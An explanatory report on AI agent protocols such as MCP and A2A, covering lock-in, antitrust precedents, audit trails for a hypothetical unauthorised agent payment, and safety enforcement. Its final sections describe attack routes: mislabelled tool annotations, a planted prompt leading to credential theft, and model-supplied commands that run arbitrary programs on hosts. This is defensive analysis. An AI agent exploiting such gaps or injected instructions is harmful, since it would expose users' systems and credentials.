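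Working code contributed a lot to TCP/IP's victory over standards designed by committees, as engineers often say. But TCP/IP also had years of funding from the US military, which adopted it as a standard, so its success wasn't purely a market choice. The IETF had a formal process too, which differed from the committees' mainly in letting people try things before the text was final.

The speed of TCP/IP's development also had a drawback. Its designers chose 32-bit addresses, which allow about 4.3 billion combinations, while OSI's addresses could be up to 160 bits long. The IETF published IPv6, a replacement with longer addresses, in the 1990s, but many networks still depend on the old ones. Parts of OSI's wider family of standards also survived, including X.509, the format used for the certificates that identify secure websites.

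Moving fast makes the most sense for agent protocols where developers are still learning what they need. A committee that had frozen MCP in 2025 would have kept the session handshake that the maintainers removed a year later. There is a stronger case for a slower process when something is hard to change after wide adoption, such as how agents identify themselves or pass on authority. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, see value in the AAIF because it brings governance into a neutral setting early, with lasting procedures for versions, conformance and changes. That is a reasonable middle course, though MCP's lack of balance and independent appeals would be easier to fix now than after governments start to rely on the protocol.

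A foundation can also seek formal recognition later. The Linux Foundation did so with SPDX, a format for listing the components of a program, which became an ISO/IEC standard in 2021 after about a decade of use. MCP could do the same with a revision that had proved stable. Developers would then have to check whether their SDK followed the ISO edition or the newest one on the project's website.

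## How an open protocol can still lock users in

Anyone can build an MCP host, and MCP's licence doesn't stop customers from moving to a rival one. Customers may still be locked in, meaning that a better supplier exists but they would lose more by switching than they would gain.

Popularity, satisfaction and habit can all look like lock-in, because customers stay in each case. A popular product has many users, but they may be free to leave. Satisfied customers stay because no rival would suit them better, so they aren't locked in even if leaving would be difficult. Customers who stay out of habit could leave easily but haven't compared the alternatives. Telling these cases apart requires an estimate of what customers would gain by leaving and how much money and work the move would take, which sales figures alone don't show.

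### The switching condition

Suppose a better supplier would be worth *g* a year to a buyer, the advantage would last *T* years, and the move would cost *C* once. The buyer is locked in if:

0 < g × T < C

In a hypothetical example, a company's agent has 50 integrations with outside tools. An integration that relies only on the specification takes one day to move to another supplier, mostly for testing. One that relies on behaviour outside the specification takes ten days, because somebody has to work out what the old supplier's software did and reproduce it. A day's work costs $1,000. Switching to a rival supplier would save the company $60,000 a year for three years, or $180,000 in all.

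| Share relying on behaviour outside the specification | Days of work | Cost of moving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | $95,000 | Switch |
| 20% | 140 | $140,000 | Switch |
| 30% | 185 | $185,000 | Stay |
| 60% | 320 | $320,000 | Stay |

The company becomes locked in at a share of about 29%. At 60%, its supplier could raise the price by almost $47,000 a year before the company had a reason to leave.

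The result depends heavily on how long the rival's advantage lasts. If it lasted only one year, the gain would be $60,000, and two non-portable integrations out of 50 would be enough to stop the company from switching. Such short advantages are realistic because AI companies overtake one another every few months. A buyer that expects to switch several times may therefore benefit from making its integrations portable in advance. Coding agents could also reduce the cost of switching. If one cut the work on each non-portable integration from ten days to three, the company with a 60% share would pay $110,000 and switch.

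### Behaviour and features outside the protocol

Some of the ten-day integrations depend on undocumented behaviour, such as the signal one server sends when a model requests a tool. Developers test with one supplier and may not notice this dependence. Prompts may also need rewriting when a developer switches to another company's model, even if both models connect to tools in exactly the same way.

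Documented behaviour can also lock users in if it belongs to a product and not to the protocol. Zuplo, which sells software for managing APIs, reports that ChatGPT freezes a server's tool descriptions when the server is approved for a workspace. The developer's later changes take effect only after an administrator reviews and publishes them, and until then calls can fail if the live server no longer matches the frozen copy. This is a sensible defence against servers that change their descriptions after approval, but developers have to plan releases around one host's approval process.

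Companies also build whole features outside the protocol. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again*, a December 2025 essay from the Social Science Research Council, describes how Anthropic added tool search and examples of tool use to its own product instead of to MCP, a few days before it donated the protocol. Tool search lets a model look up the tools it needs without first reading every definition. According to the essay, Anthropic probably didn't mean to gain an advantage over other MCP clients, but such features could give it one.

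Under the definition above, tool search alone isn't lock-in, because the same servers still work in other hosts. It would create lock-in if developers built servers with hundreds of tools that only a host with search could handle.

OpenAI publishes instructions for converting a Claude Code plugin into one for its own products, which give a good picture of what is portable. A developer can reuse a remote MCP server, and can keep the plugin's skills (written instructions for the model, with any scripts they need) after removing references to Claude. Several other parts don't carry over:

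- Hooks, which run code at set points in the agent's work, can't go into OpenAI's public directory.
- OpenAI's products don't show the prompts through which Claude asks for a user's settings at installation.
- They don't support Claude's live artifacts, which users can reopen and refresh.

Likewise, OpenAI offers its developer plugin for Claude Code and Cursor, but without the OpenAI platform connector that Codex users get.

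### Agents on the provider's servers

Developers used to run most agents' loops on their own machines. After each tool call, their program sent the whole conversation back to the model, so ten calls in a row meant sending it eleven times. They could switch models without changing much of the program.

OpenAI's Responses API moved the agent loop to OpenAI's servers in March 2025. OpenAI can now store the conversation, run its own web and file search, and call other companies' MCP servers over the internet. Google's Interactions API works similarly, and Anthropic offers code execution, MCP calls and context management on its own servers. Running these steps on the provider's servers saves developers time and network traffic.

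A developer who leaves such a service may have to replace the loop, move stored conversations and rebuild searchable collections of files. MCP helps with none of this, since it covers only the connection between a host and its tools. Open Responses, the written specification based on OpenAI's API, makes it easier to find another service that accepts the same messages, but it doesn't transfer the data that the old provider holds.

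A provider's own tools may also have a speed advantage when the provider hosts the agent. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* points out that OpenAI's file search runs close to the agent, whereas a call to another company's MCP server has to leave OpenAI's network and return. The argument is plausible, but the essay gives no measurements. If each trip added a fifth of a second, an agent that made 30 calls would take six seconds longer. A person waiting for an answer would notice the delay, but it would hardly matter on an hour-long job. Speed attracts developers to the provider's tools, but they become locked in only when their agents depend on tools that no other company offers.

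The essay proposes that providers let developers run MCP servers on the providers' machines, next to the agent. In December 2025, the large hosted services accepted only remote servers. The change would remove most of the delay but put more of the developers' software on the providers' infrastructure. It would reduce lock-in only if the same server could run elsewhere unchanged.

Some agents still run locally while others move to the cloud. The essay cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who thinks Claude Code may have gained momentum because it runs on the user's computer, with the user's own files and settings. Developers who choose such agents keep more of their data and tools outside the provider's control.

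### Directories and app stores

A developer can publish an MCP server anywhere on the web, but most ChatGPT users will look for it in OpenAI's directory, which OpenAI controls independently of the protocol. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Plugins*, the company reviews each plugin and may remove an approved one that later breaks its policies. Plugins may sell only physical goods and should do something that OpenAI's products don't. A plugin could therefore lose its place in the directory if OpenAI adds a built-in tool that does the same job, even though the plugin's server still conforms to MCP.

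Some of the rules protect users and competitors. For example, a tool's description may not disparage rival tools or try to make the model prefer that tool. Another rule bans extra charges for people who use a service through ChatGPT, which keeps prices down for them but also prevents developers from passing on any extra cost of serving them.

A developer who moves from Claude's directory to OpenAI's can keep the server, but not the listing or the approval. The audience is probably a larger loss, because customers who found a tool in one host won't automatically follow it to another.

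### How far the Android comparison fits

Android shows how a company can control a market around open code. About 72% of the world's smartphones run it, and anyone can use and change the open-source version. But many Android apps depend on Google Play Services and Google's map data, which aren't part of the open code. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* argues that Google's power comes from owning these additions, and that AI companies could gain similar power without controlling MCP's specification. Amazon's phone failed without Google's services, but Amazon's Kindle devices and Meta's headsets run Android without them, so some products can manage without Google's additions.

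Google also used contracts, which the European Commission ruled illegal in 2018. Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) describes three kinds:

- To license Google's app store, manufacturers had to preinstall Google Search and Chrome.
- To preinstall the app store and Google Search, they had to promise not to sell any devices with versions of Android that Google hadn't approved.
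- To receive a share of Google's advertising revenue, manufacturers and mobile networks had to agree not to preinstall a rival search service on certain devices.

A lower court annulled the finding on the revenue-sharing deals in 2022 and reduced the fine from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice upheld the rest on 2 July 2026. One dispute was whether people keep preinstalled apps out of habit or because they are satisfied with them. The court accepted that people tend to keep them, and that Google hadn't shown that quality or users' preferences alone explained this behaviour.

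The comparison between Android and agents fits best for the features that companies add to the open base. File search, stored conversations and directories are to MCP roughly what Play Services is to Android. The comparison fits less well for contracts, because no AI company is known to make developers promise to avoid rival hosts. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish instructions for building apps that work in both companies' products.

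Server authors also have more freedom than phone makers had. A phone normally ships with one version of Android, while a single MCP server can serve Claude, ChatGPT and Visual Studio Code at the same time. Customers who build a complete agent on one provider's service have less freedom, because they usually can't run it on several providers at once without rebuilding parts of it.

### From the Apps SDK to MCP Apps

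The most encouraging case is the move from OpenAI's Apps SDK to MCP Apps, a shared extension. OpenAI launched the SDK in October 2025. It let other companies' apps show buttons, maps and forms inside ChatGPT, but these interfaces relied on functions that only ChatGPT had. sunpeak (2026), which makes a framework for such apps, says that "building for ChatGPT meant building only for ChatGPT".

The Model Context Protocol Blog (2025) announced the proposal for MCP Apps that November and gave the risk of fragmentation as a reason, since developers had begun to solve the same problem in incompatible ways. The extension became official on 26 January 2026, and ChatGPT's support from 4 February completed the change, which took about four months in all.

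With MCP Apps, a tool's description includes the address of a web page on the server. The host fetches the page, shows it in an isolated frame inside the conversation, and exchanges messages with it in the same JSON-RPC format MCP uses elsewhere. The following table, from OpenAI's *Add UI to your MCP server*, shows what now works across hosts and what still needs ChatGPT.

| Task | Field or function | Portable? |
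|---|---|---|
| Link a tool to its interface | `_meta.ui.resourceUri` | Yes |
| Receive the tool's results | `ui/notifications/tool-result` | Yes |
| Call a tool from the interface | `tools/call` | Yes |
| Send a follow-up message | `ui/message` | Yes |
| Take payment in ChatGPT's own payment sheet | `window.openai.requestCheckout` | No |
| Pick files from the user's ChatGPT library | `window.openai.selectFiles` | No |
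| Open a dialog that ChatGPT controls | `window.openai.requestModal` | No |
| Save the interface's state through ChatGPT | `window.openai.setWidgetState` | No |

How much of an app is portable depends on what it does. An interactive weather map needs only what the first four rows list. A shop that uses ChatGPT's payment sheet would need a different checkout in another host, though OpenAI currently offers the sheet only to selected marketplaces. Other shops send customers to a checkout page on their own website, which works with any host that can open a link.

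Some gaps appeared in the first weeks. In *MCP Apps open standard migration*, Katerina_Kanellopoul described trying to use only the shared standard in February 2026. Images and other resources didn't appear in the published app until the developer repeated the list of permitted websites in an OpenAI-specific field. The app also lost its results when the user reloaded the page, which the developer had to fix with ChatGPT's state function.

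OpenAI has since added more of its own features while also adopting more of the shared standard. According to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, ChatGPT gained its own new file functions in March, adopted the shared settings for colours and styles in May, and deprecated an OpenAI-specific visibility field in July in favour of the shared one. OpenAI's *Reference* retains one small requirement that an app must list an outside website in an OpenAI-specific field for ChatGPT to treat the app's links to that site as trusted.

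Some of the portability also comes from the official library rather than the specification. Anthropic's *Building cross-platform MCP Apps* explains that the library detects whether an app is running in Claude or ChatGPT, and that its helper functions write the metadata each host needs. The hosts still set their own rules for the `domain` field, the web address an app's interface runs from. For Claude, a developer has to compute it from a hash of the server's address. A developer working from the specification alone would have to discover such differences and handle them separately.

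By May 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Extension Support Matrix* listed eight clients that supported MCP Apps, including Claude, ChatGPT and Cursor. This shows that competitors can quickly turn a private feature into a shared one when all of them benefit. It is weaker evidence that they can do so for features that bring in money, such as the payment sheet, or that depend on data the host holds, such as the file library. Those two features are still specific to ChatGPT.

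### Making Microsoft document its code

If companies don't share a feature voluntarily, a regulator can sometimes make them explain how it works. The European Commission required this of Microsoft in a case about work group servers, the computers that store an office's files, run its printers and manage its user accounts. Most office PCs ran Windows, so a rival's server had to communicate with them as a Windows server did, but Microsoft kept many of the rules for doing so secret.

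| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1998 | Sun Microsystems asks Microsoft for the specifications, and Microsoft refuses |
| March 2004 | The Commission orders disclosure within 120 days and fines Microsoft €497 million, partly for bundling its media player with Windows |
| November 2005 | The Commission threatens a penalty of €2 million a day |
| July 2006 | It sets a penalty of €280.5 million for incomplete and inaccurate documentation |
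| September 2007 | An EU court upholds the 2004 order |
| December 2007 | The open-source project Samba obtains a licence |
| February 2008 | The Commission imposes a further €899 million for unreasonable prices, which a court later cuts to €860 million |

The 2004 order required "complete and accurate specifications for all the Protocols implemented in" Windows work group servers. The new documents were therefore correct only if they matched Microsoft's code. The European Commission had outside experts examine the documents and appointed a trustee, Neil Barrett, from four candidates Microsoft had proposed. The 2006 penalty came to €1.5 million a day for 187 days.

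The European Commission also limited what Microsoft could charge for the information, ruling out any charge for the "strategic value" that came from its market power. It found that Microsoft had charged too much until 22 October 2007 (*Commission imposes €899 million penalty on Microsoft for non-compliance*, 2008). The fines totaled about €1.64 billion after the court's reduction. The disclosure was due in 120 days but took more than three and a half years to reach Samba on terms it could use.

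Samba is free software that lets other systems act as Windows servers. Its developers had recorded messages between computers and worked out the rules from them, much as developers do today with a private AI service. This had worked well for sharing files and printers, but Samba still couldn't fully imitate Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and their permissions. A version that could came out in December 2012, five years after the licence.

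Page and Childers (2008), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the European Microsoft Decision*, call the licence "by far the most important tangible outcome" of the case. IBM, Apple, Sun and Novell all built products on Samba, so the licence could benefit many customers. Microsoft also published the protocols on its website. But Page and Childers weren't sure the result would help innovation in the long run, because detailed documentation also makes a product easier to clone, which could reduce the reward for inventing it.

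A parallel American programme greatly improved Microsoft's documentation but achieved less. It left out the protocols that servers use with one another, which Samba needed, and it let Microsoft charge for patents on terms that open-source developers couldn't accept. As a result, the developers most able to compete with Microsoft couldn't use the improved documentation.

MCP's specification and SDKs are already public, so it doesn't need a remedy of this kind. The remedy fits hosted agents better, because outsiders can't read the code that runs them. But a regulator would normally have to prove that the provider was dominant before imposing such an order, and a hosted service can change many times during the case. The 2004 order required Microsoft to keep its documents up to date, but doing that for a service that changes every month would be much more work.

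Documentation also removes only part of the cost of leaving. In the earlier example, suppose full documentation cut the work on each non-portable integration from ten days to six. A company with 40% non-portable integrations would see its switching cost fall from $230,000 to $150,000, which is less than the $180,000 it would gain, so it would switch. At 60%, switching would still cost $200,000, so the company would stay.

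## What an auditor can check

The experts in the Microsoft case compared documents with code. An auditor of an AI agent also has to find out what the system did on a particular day and whether a rule allowed it. Auditability therefore consists of three separate abilities:

- to know the rule that applied at the time
- to see what happened, meaning which messages the programs exchanged and what they did as a result
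- to attribute each action to a person, an agent or a component, such as one server

A system can offer one of these without the others. If ten employees share a password, a payment log may describe every transfer in detail without showing who ordered any of them.

Open source code mainly helps an auditor inspect how the software works. Anyone can read MCP's SDKs, but they can't tell from the source which version a company ran on a given day or what its agent sent to the bank. Ordinary logs help an auditor find out what the software did, up to a point. Programmers write them to find bugs, and a line such as `payment ok, 212 ms` is enough for that, but it omits the payee and the person who asked for the payment. Whoever runs the system can also edit the logs.

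Siddique (2026) argues in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that neither authorization nor the operator's records let an outsider who distrusts the operator check what happened. Authorization establishes whether a client may make a call, and the records show what the operator's system reported.

### When the code is the rule

An audit compares conduct with a stated rule. If developers treat a popular SDK as the real definition of a protocol, the auditor has to extract the rule from source code, and the next release may change it. SDK releases are far more frequent than specification revisions.

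If an SDK's code is the standard, that code can't violate it. When the Python client failed to check which service had issued an access token, an auditor could report the gap only by comparing the client with the specification.

Defenders of code can reply that it is more exact than prose. MCP recommends asking the user to confirm "sensitive operations" but doesn't define them, so two auditors could disagree about whether a $5 payment is one. With a program, an auditor can read the source to see whether it asks for confirmation at $5. Frequent releases needn't matter much, because package registries keep old versions and an auditor can run the one that was in use.

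Code is very good evidence of what a program does, but much weaker evidence of what its makers intended. One gap MCPGuard found was that the Python SDK had no limit on cost priority. The code alone doesn't show whether anyone intended a limit, but the schema does. An auditor therefore needs the specification to know the rule and the exact code to reconstruct events. The code is enough for both only if its makers have declared it normative and stopped changing it, as with some speech codecs.

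### An unauthorised payment

Suppose Ana, who works at a small company, asks her assistant program to deal with a supplier's invoice. The assistant uses A2A to pass the job to the company's accounts agent. That agent calls two MCP tools on different servers, `read_invoice` to get the text of the invoice and `create_payment` to pay it through the bank. The bank sends $18,000 to a stranger's account, and no manager approved the payment.

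An auditor can narrow down the cause by comparing the account number at each step:

1. If the original invoice and the text from `read_invoice` differ, the fault lies with the document server.
2. If that text and the arguments of `create_payment` differ, the accounts agent changed the number, most likely through an error by its model.
3. If those arguments and the bank's record of the transfer differ, the fault lies with the payment server.

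If all the numbers match, the invoice itself was probably fraudulent, and the auditor has to find out why the agent could pay it without approval.

These comparisons only work if the messages contained the right information and somebody kept them. The table shows how each protocol handles the records an auditor would want.

| Record | MCP, for the two tool calls | A2A, for the hand-over |
|---|---|---|
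| The request | Requires the tool's name and its inputs | Requires a task ID, permits a history |
| The outcome | Requires a result or an error | Requires a task state |
| The time | Omits | Permits |
| The calling program | Recommends a name, which nobody verifies | Requires authentication |
| The human user | Permits, through an access token | Permits, in custom metadata |
| A link between related calls | Permits | Recommends |
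| Human approval | Recommends asking, omits a record of the answer | Permits a request for input |
| The model's reasoning | Omits | Omits |
| A stored copy | Recommends, for clients | Recommends |
| Proof that nobody altered the copy | Omits | Omits |

Attribution is the weakest part of the MCP column. Model Context Protocol warns that client and server names are self-reported and that programs shouldn't base security decisions on them. The bank's log may attribute the payment to "accounts-agent 2.1", but any program could have used that name. An access token is better evidence, but MCP only recommends authorization for remote servers. The 2025 text of A2A is stricter and requires servers to authenticate every request. Authentication would identify Ana's assistant, though not necessarily Ana.

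The missing time matters because each company can add its own timestamps, but their clocks may disagree. If the bank's clock runs three minutes slow, the payment may appear to come before the agent read the invoice. In A2A, a task must have an ID and a state, but its timestamp and history are optional, according to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*.

The payment server could leave better evidence of approval by using MCP's elicitation feature to ask for confirmation. The bank would then have a message containing Ana's answer. But the client supplies that answer, and a badly written host could fill it in without asking her.

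The protocols contain little guidance on keeping any of this. Model Context Protocol recommends that clients log tool use for audit purposes, but its list of security duties for servers doesn't mention logging. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* recommends that both sides log task IDs and that companies audit task creation and critical changes in task state. Even if Ana's company kept everything it could, it would have only its own side of each call. According to AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 conference talk, Alex Volkov of Weights & Biases, which makes monitoring software, pointed out that a developer can see an agent call a remote tool without seeing what the tool then does.

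### Which gaps belong in a protocol

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, looked for such omissions systematically. They read the specifications of five protocols as of June 2026 and checked each for six things that a group of agents would need in order to make decisions together:

- membership, or rules for admitting and removing agents
- deliberation, or a structured way to challenge claims
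- voting
- preservation of dissent, so that minority views stay in the record
- escalation to a human
- audit, which they define as tamper-evident logs from which somebody can reconstruct a decision

A protocol scored two points for full support, one for partial support and none if the feature was absent.

| Protocol | Purpose | Partial support | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Gives agents access to tools | Audit | 1 |
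| A2A | Hands tasks to other agents | Membership | 1 |
| ACP | Structures messages and negotiation | Membership, deliberation | 2 |
| ANP | Routes messages between agents | None | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Registers agents on the Ethereum blockchain | Membership, audit | 2 |

No protocol fully supported any requirement, and none supported voting, dissent or human escalation even in part. The exact scores are less reliable, which Kang and Diponegoro partly acknowledge by listing the judgement behind each "partial" as a limitation. They gave MCP a point for audit because sessions kept track of a connection and tool calls returned structured results, but the July revision removed sessions a month later. They gave no credit for elicitation because, although it asks for user input, it has no rules about which decisions must go to a human. By their own definition, though, a feature that meets part of a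 requirement should count as partial.

They may also have marked A2A too low on audit. They describe its optional Traceability extension as adding identifiers that link events, but Google's *A2A Extensions* describes a structured log of every tool and agent that an agent called, with the logs of other agents nested inside. In the payment case, the log could list both `read_invoice` and `create_payment`. However, the accounts agent would write the log itself, so it wouldn't count as tamper-evident. Names are a poor guide here too, because Aion publishes another A2A extension called Traceability that only passes on identifiers for tracing.

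A harder question for the study is whether a protocol should have these features at all. Email's protocol, for comparison, requires each server that relays a message to add its name and the time, so people can trace the route later. But it has no rules for how a company's board votes by email or how long the company keeps its messages.

One test of whether a feature belongs in the protocol is whether separately run programs have to agree on it before it can work. Identifiers that link calls, a timestamp format and a way to identify the caller all pass this test. Voting mostly fails, because a company whose five agents review a design can choose its own voting rule without consulting anyone else. Requiring voting in MCP would also burden the author of a simple weather server for no benefit.

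Kang and Diponegoro reply that without shared formats, every application has to reinvent governance, and no common audit tool can read the results. That is a good reason to add an optional extension, which they think would suit A2A, but a weaker reason to change the core of either protocol. They accept that companies can build governance systems on top of the existing protocols.

Tamper evidence falls in between. In their example, each event includes a hash of the previous one, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Changing an old event would change its fingerprint and break the chain. But an operator who holds the whole chain and its signing keys can rewrite every later event to hide the change. To prevent this, someone outside the company has to hold a recent fingerprint. A protocol can standardise the fingerprint's format, but the company has to find an outsider to keep it.

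### What the July 2026 revision changed

The July revision made MCP traffic easier to record where it enters or leaves a company's network. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* requires every HTTP request to include its method in one header and every tool call to include the tool's name in another. A gateway, a program that checks traffic passing through it, can log a tool name such as `create_payment` without reading the message body.

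The server must reject a request if its headers and body disagree. Without this rule, an agent could put `read_invoice` in the header and `create_payment` in the body, and the gateway's log would show a harmless read. Earlier revisions lacked the rule, so the specification recommends that gateways that use these headers to enforce policy refuse requests made under an older revision.

The headers normally leave out the amount and the payee. A server can have certain inputs copied into headers, but developers shouldn't do this with sensitive data because every intermediary can read it. Local servers that don't use HTTP have no headers.

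Trace context is the more useful change for the payment case, because it can connect calls to different servers. It is a set of optional fields, of which the most important looks like this:

`traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first two digits give the format's version. The next 32 characters identify the whole job, so both tool calls could carry the same value. The next 16 identify the step that made the call. The final `01` means the caller may have recorded the trace. Developers already used these fields, and Model Context Protocol (2026) standardized their names so traces would match across SDKs.

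Tracing is still a debugging tool, and many companies save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. If Ana's company keeps 1%, there is a 99% chance that it has discarded the trace of the bad payment. An auditor would want the company to keep every trace that involves money. Any program can also invent or copy an identifier, so a matching trace suggests a connection but doesn't prove it.

Siddique argues that evidence attached to each call matters more now that sessions are gone. With a session, at least one component handled a whole interaction, whereas now any copy of a server can handle any request. This is right for the server's side, but a session covered only one client and one server, so it wouldn't have linked the invoice to the payment. The accounts agent's host made both calls and can still record both, although an outsider would have to trust that record.

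Retries can make payments harder to audit. If the connection breaks before the bank's server has replied, Model Context Protocol requires the client to send the request again under a new ID. The auditor may then find two `create_payment` requests and has to establish whether the bank paid once or twice. A server can prevent this confusion by giving the payment its own identifier, like those that have replaced sessions. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) recommends such identifiers over hidden session state because the model can see them. Auditors can see them too, in the ordinary record of each call.

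The revision also deprecated logging, under SEP-2577, but auditors lose little as a result. Under Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), a server may send log messages only if the client asks for them, and the client may discard them. The messages must not contain personal identifying information, so they couldn't have named the person who ordered a payment.

### The audit work so far

In March 2026, MCP's maintainers listed audit trails among the needs of large companies. The maintainers expected extensions to meet most of these needs but had no working group for them yet, according to WorkOS's *MCP's 2026 roadmap makes enterprise readiness a top priority* (2026). In August, Soria Parra and Delimarsky wrote in *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026) that most of the resulting work had arrived as authorization improvements.

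The current roadmap, updated on 16 November, has five priority areas and no item for an audit trail (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The project's list of accepted and final proposals, which runs to October, doesn't include one either. The roadmap includes agent identity, which should help with attribution. MCP's authorization assumes that a person approves access in a browser, but many callers are now agents acting for somebody who isn't there. The maintainers want a standard way for such an agent to prove its own identity or its user's permission. The next revision is due on 30 March 2027, and the maintainers' review of proposals for it closes two and a half months earlier.

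The closest thing to audit work is SEP-1763, a proposal for interceptors, which are components that inspect or change messages at set points, such as just before a tool call. An interceptor could block payments to unknown accounts and record each decision. Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter* lists the proposal as a draft and a sample audit logger as in progress, without a target date for either. The working group's leaders come from Bloomberg, Saxo Bank and the retailer Nordstrom. According to the charter, companies already build such components separately, and most of these components don't work together.

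Siddique's own project, cMCP, goes further by trying to produce records that outsiders can check. It runs a gateway in a part of the processor that the machine's operator can't read or alter. The gateway checks each tool call against a written policy and signs a record of the decision. Anyone can then use the chip maker's published keys to verify which code and policy produced the record.

In the payment case, this would prove that the gateway saw a call to `create_payment` and that the policy allowed it. It wouldn't prove that the policy was sensible or that the bank's server carried out the call, because the records currently stop at the gateway. Siddique also acknowledges that researchers with physical access to a machine extracted signing keys from two of the main processor types, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The project is still a developer preview.

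### The record-keeping duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Other articles require the system's provider and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs they control for at least six months. For stand-alone high-risk systems, these duties apply from December 2027.

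Paying invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 12 wouldn't cover Ana's company. The article would cover an agent that reads job applications through one tool and ranks the applicants through another.

| | Article 12 and related duties | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what must comply | The AI system, its provider and its user | Clients and servers |
| Recording | The system must be able to do it automatically | Clients should log tool use |
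| Storage | At least six months | No rule |
| Contents | Whatever the purposes above require | No list of fields for a log |

A host could conform to MCP and still break the law by keeping no records. Keeping its own thorough log could satisfy Article 12 without any new MCP feature. The Act is fairly vague about what logs must contain, so harmonised standards will have to supply the detail. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. MCP's messages have no standard field for the time or for the person who checked a result.

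Neither the Act nor MCP ensures that an employer can get the logs it needs to explain a remote tool's output. The Act's six-month duty applies to logs under a party's control. If another company runs the server that ranks applicants, its internal logs may be outside the employer's control, and the employer may be unable to explain a ranking without them. The employer can ask for access in the contract, which is easier before a complaint than after one.

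### What to pin

Pinning something means recording its exact version so that an auditor can recover it later. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessada-Vial, 2026) distinguishes the configuration a company approved from any particular run of it. An auditor needs a record of both, because a run can depart from what the company approved. All five monitoring platforms the paper compares record what happened during a run, but none keeps an unchangeable record of the whole approved configuration.

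The first thing to check is the specification revision, because it determines which rule applies. A single revision may not cover the whole system. pgEdge's *MCP Specification Compliance* describes a server that supports both the original 2024 revision and the latest one, and chooses between them for each request. Every request under the July revision has to include its revision, so a complete log already shows which one applied.

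The auditor also needs the exact SDK version, since two SDKs can support the same specification revision but lack different checks. MCP has no standard field for the SDK version, so the auditor has to get it from the company's own list of installed packages. The auditor still needs to know the specification revision, because the SDK version alone doesn't determine it. Model Context Protocol explains that version 2 of the TypeScript SDK keeps using the 2025 form of the protocol until a developer turns on the new one.

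The third is the configuration, which is the easiest to forget. It includes the model, its instructions, the rules for human approval, the share of traces the company keeps, and the tools as they were presented to the model. The same code can pay an invoice with or without Ana's approval, depending on one setting.

Tool descriptions need special care because a remote server can change them at any time. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) discusses a proposal to make servers publish a fingerprint of every tool so that clients could notice a change. MCP hadn't adopted it as of May 2026, but a company can already save each list of tools and compute the fingerprints itself. However, a fingerprint of the description wouldn't reveal a change in the server's code. For example, the bank could change what `create_payment` does without changing its description.

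## Which safety guarantees hold, and who enforces them

A safety guarantee is supposed to prevent a bad payment, rather than explain it after the money has gone, as an audit can. A guarantee consists of a property, a party that promises it and a component that enforces it. Suppose Ana's company promises its bank that no agent will pay an invoice without a manager's approval. The property is approval before payment. The host program that runs the accounts agent enforces it by asking for approval before each `create_payment` call. If a programmer turns off the approval prompt, the company's promise still stands but nothing enforces it.

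### What MCP promises

Most of the promises in MCP's documents concern software that other people write.

| Promise | Word in the text | Where the enforcing code runs |
|---|---|---|
| A person can refuse a tool call | SHOULD | Host |
| The client distrusts a tool's annotations unless it trusts the server | MUST | Host |
| The user sees the exact command before a one-click installation of a local server | MUST | Host |
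| The server controls access to its tools | MUST | Server |
| The server refuses tokens issued for other services | MUST | Server, with optional help from the SDK |
| The client uses its credentials only with the authorization server that issued them | MUST | Client, usually in the SDK |

A protocol is a written specification, so it can't enforce its own rules. At most, it can require each message to include something visible, such as a version number, so that the receiving program can reject messages without it. The bank's server can't check for consent this way, because it receives the same `create_payment` call whether or not the host asked Ana first. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification states on its front page that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and recommends that developers build consent and access control into their applications.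 The November 2025 revision has the same sentence.

Annotations describe a tool's behaviour, for example that it only reads data. A malicious server could label a tool that deletes files as read-only, so clients must distrust annotations from unknown servers. This rule is a MUST, but a tester can't observe from outside whether a client "considers" an annotation untrusted. The rule protects users only if the host never skips a confirmation because of an untrusted label.

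Access control is also a MUST, but MCP's own login system is optional, as the consultancy IntuitionLabs points out. A server can use another method, and some use none. The security company Trend Micro counted 492 servers that anyone on the network could reach without authentication or encryption, according to Forkast. Together they offered 1,402 tools. Some of these servers may be harmless, since a public weather server, for example, has little need for a login.

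The July 2026 revision changed who has to enforce some of these properties. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that it moved enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines they run. For example, the revision replaced sessions with identifiers, and if a server doesn't check who is calling, anyone who obtains the identifier of a shopping basket can open the basket. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore forbids servers to treat possession of an identifier as proof of identity. An SDK can't easily make this check for them, because it handles the identifier as ordinary text. Gal Meiri, who leads AI security research at the network company Akamai, also thinks the revision leaves the critical boundaries to developers, but credits it with removing major older risks.

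### Commands that start local servers

The best-known dispute over who should enforce a safety property began in April 2026 with a report from the security company OX Security. It concerns local servers, which run on the same machine as the host. To start one, the host gives the SDK a command, and the SDK has the operating system run it. The SDK doesn't check that the command starts an MCP server. If the command starts a different program, the SDK returns an error, but by then the program has already run.

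Running the command is harmless if the application's developer wrote it. But if the application lets a stranger or a language model supply the command, that person or model can run any program with the application's privileges. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a critical vulnerability at the core of MCP, present in the official SDKs for every language. The company used it to run commands on six live platforms. It also got a trial entry listed in nine of the eleven MCP server directories it tested.

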